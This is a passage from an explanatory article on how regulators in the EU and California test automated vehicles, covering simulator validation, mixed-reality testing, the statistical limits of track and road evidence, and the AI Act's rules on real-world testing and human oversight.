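The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other parameters, so a manufacturer can't just prepare for a published list. In one test for overreaction, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The road tests include closed lanes and officers directing traffic, the two hazards behind Waymo's latest recalls.

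Simulation cannot replace the physical tests on the minimum list, which the authority must carry out or watch. The manufacturer must also show that the car is safe in conditions that nobody tested physically. It must show that the car is no riskier than manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A few dozen track runs can't establish that, so much of the evidence is likely to come from simulation.

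The yearly report must show that the car's record on the road is consistent with its pre-launch assessment. This comparison could reveal that the simulator was too lenient, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

So far, the EU has allowed only up to 1,500 registrations per year for each type of these vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed tests for self-parking cars as a step towards lifting that limit for them. It caps their speed at 30 km/h while they park themselves and leaves the rules on simulation unchanged.

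### How a simulator earns credibility

The 2022 regulation asks manufacturers to justify a simulator in roughly these steps:

1. Define its scope. The manufacturer describes the tools, their purpose, their assumptions and their known limits, and explains how large a difference from reality is acceptable.
2. Check the software. Engineers look for coding faults, estimate numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most.
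3. Compare it with reality. Possible measures include how often the sensors detect an object, the car's position and speed, and the moment it starts to brake. The comparison can cover one part, such as the model of a sensor, or the whole system.
4. Estimate the uncertainty. Engineers work out how errors in the data and the models affect the final result, and add a safety margin where necessary.
5. Document everything in a "simulation handbook", including software versions, data sources and staff training. The authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests.

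The outcome is an "envelope" of conditions within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. Suppose a manufacturer has compared simulated and real braking on dry roads at 20 to 60 km/h, and the stopping distances never differed by more than half a metre. If the simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian at 50 km/h, that is a credible pass. If it stops 30 centimetres short, the real car might hit the pedestrian. A pass at 80 km/h, or on a wet road, is outside the envelope and shouldn't count.

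This is a good procedure, but it has gaps. The manufacturer proposes the accuracy threshold, so much depends on how hard the authority questions it. The suggested measures also leave out how often simulated and physical tests agree on whether the car passed, which is the most useful measure for a tester.

The regulation also requires enough comparisons to ensure that the simulator works equally well in scenarios that were not compared. That is hard to show for emergency manoeuvres that are too dangerous to measure on a track.

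### Does mixed reality count?

The EU definitions cover mixed reality without naming it. They define *vehicle-in-the-loop* as a "fusion environment" that combines a real test vehicle with a virtual environment, on a test bench or a track. This definition is broader than the usual one, in which all sensor input is simulated, and it includes virtual objects merged into real camera images.

It is less clear whether a mixed-reality run could count as one of the required physical tests. The regulation's definition of a test track allows testers to introduce other road users with dummies or through "sensor stimulation", meaning artificial signals. On that reading, a run in which a real car brakes for a virtual pedestrian on a track is a track test. But the regulation also bars testers from replacing the physical tests with simulation, which might exclude such a run because the pedestrian is simulated.

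A cautious manufacturer would use dummies for the minimum list and mixed reality for additional cases. It would also need to show that its equipment doesn't distort the results, because the regulation requires evidence that changes made to the driving system for testing don't affect them. At city speeds, it would have to correct for the delay that virtual objects add or prove that the delay doesn't affect the results.

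### Should virtual evidence count for more?

Andreas Richter, who manages work on operational design domains at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, argued to Autonomous Vehicle International that driving thousands of kilometres on the same roads covers only a small set of variations, which simulation can extend to extreme conditions. Real-world tests would then verify a sample. Simulated tests are also practical to repeat whenever the software changes, unlike road tests.

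The argument against relying more on virtual tests is that a lenient simulator creates false confidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and those results also differed from reality. If regulators gave virtual passes more weight, a manufacturer would have a stronger incentive to choose a simulator that made its car look safer than it is.

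Richter also wants physical checks, so the disagreement is over how many are enough. Suppose an authority repeats 50 randomly chosen simulated passes on a track, and the car passes every one. By the 3/p rule, up to 6% of the simulated passes could still be wrong. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong would take about 3,000 track runs without a failure. At the pace of Fremont's team, that is 60 days of testing, not counting the time to set up each scenario.

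A sample of 50 is therefore large enough to reveal a bad simulator but too small to certify a very good one. The EU's refusal to let simulation replace its minimum physical tests seems reasonable for now. A stronger case for relaxing that rule would need published comparisons of verdicts from virtual and physical tests, especially in borderline cases.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026), Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

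### California's permits

California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers for rides.

This system lets regulators see how a car behaves in real traffic before the driver is removed, but the miles driven are weak statistical evidence. Suppose a company drives 50,000 supervised miles without a crash before it applies to remove the driver. By the 3/p rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the car and driver together crash less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. For comparison, human drivers in Michigan crash once every 333,000 miles.

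The permits are more useful as a means of control, because a company expands in stages and the state can restrict it when something goes wrong, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. An EU authority has to decide much more before the first car goes into service, so it has more reason to examine the simulator.

### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The EU regulates many other uses of AI through its AI Act, but most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles because they have their own approval laws. The Act imposes its strictest ordinary requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some areas of education.

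As adopted in 2024, the Act allows companies to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The company needs an approved plan, and a test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is possible for a rejected job application but not for a collision.

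A company can also test in a *regulatory sandbox*, where an authority supervises a system's development for a limited time. The authority's final report can help the company show that the system complies with the Act. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside laboratories and simulated environments, so an experiment entirely in virtual reality doesn't need a real-world testing plan.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

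### Testing whether human oversight works

One of the postponed requirements is that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They should understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to override or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this.

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the overseer would notice a mistake. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals might have passed all three checks.

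The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch and whether they step in correctly. Langer and colleagues point out that such experiments are expensive, need specialists in human behaviour, and produce results that may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

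They suggest using a checklist first, and running an experiment only when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. Regulators should normally require an experiment for systems that can injure people.

Virtual reality could make those experiments safer and easier to repeat. But frequent errors keep people alert, so regulators would need to specify how long a session lasts, how rarely errors occur, and how many the overseer must catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.
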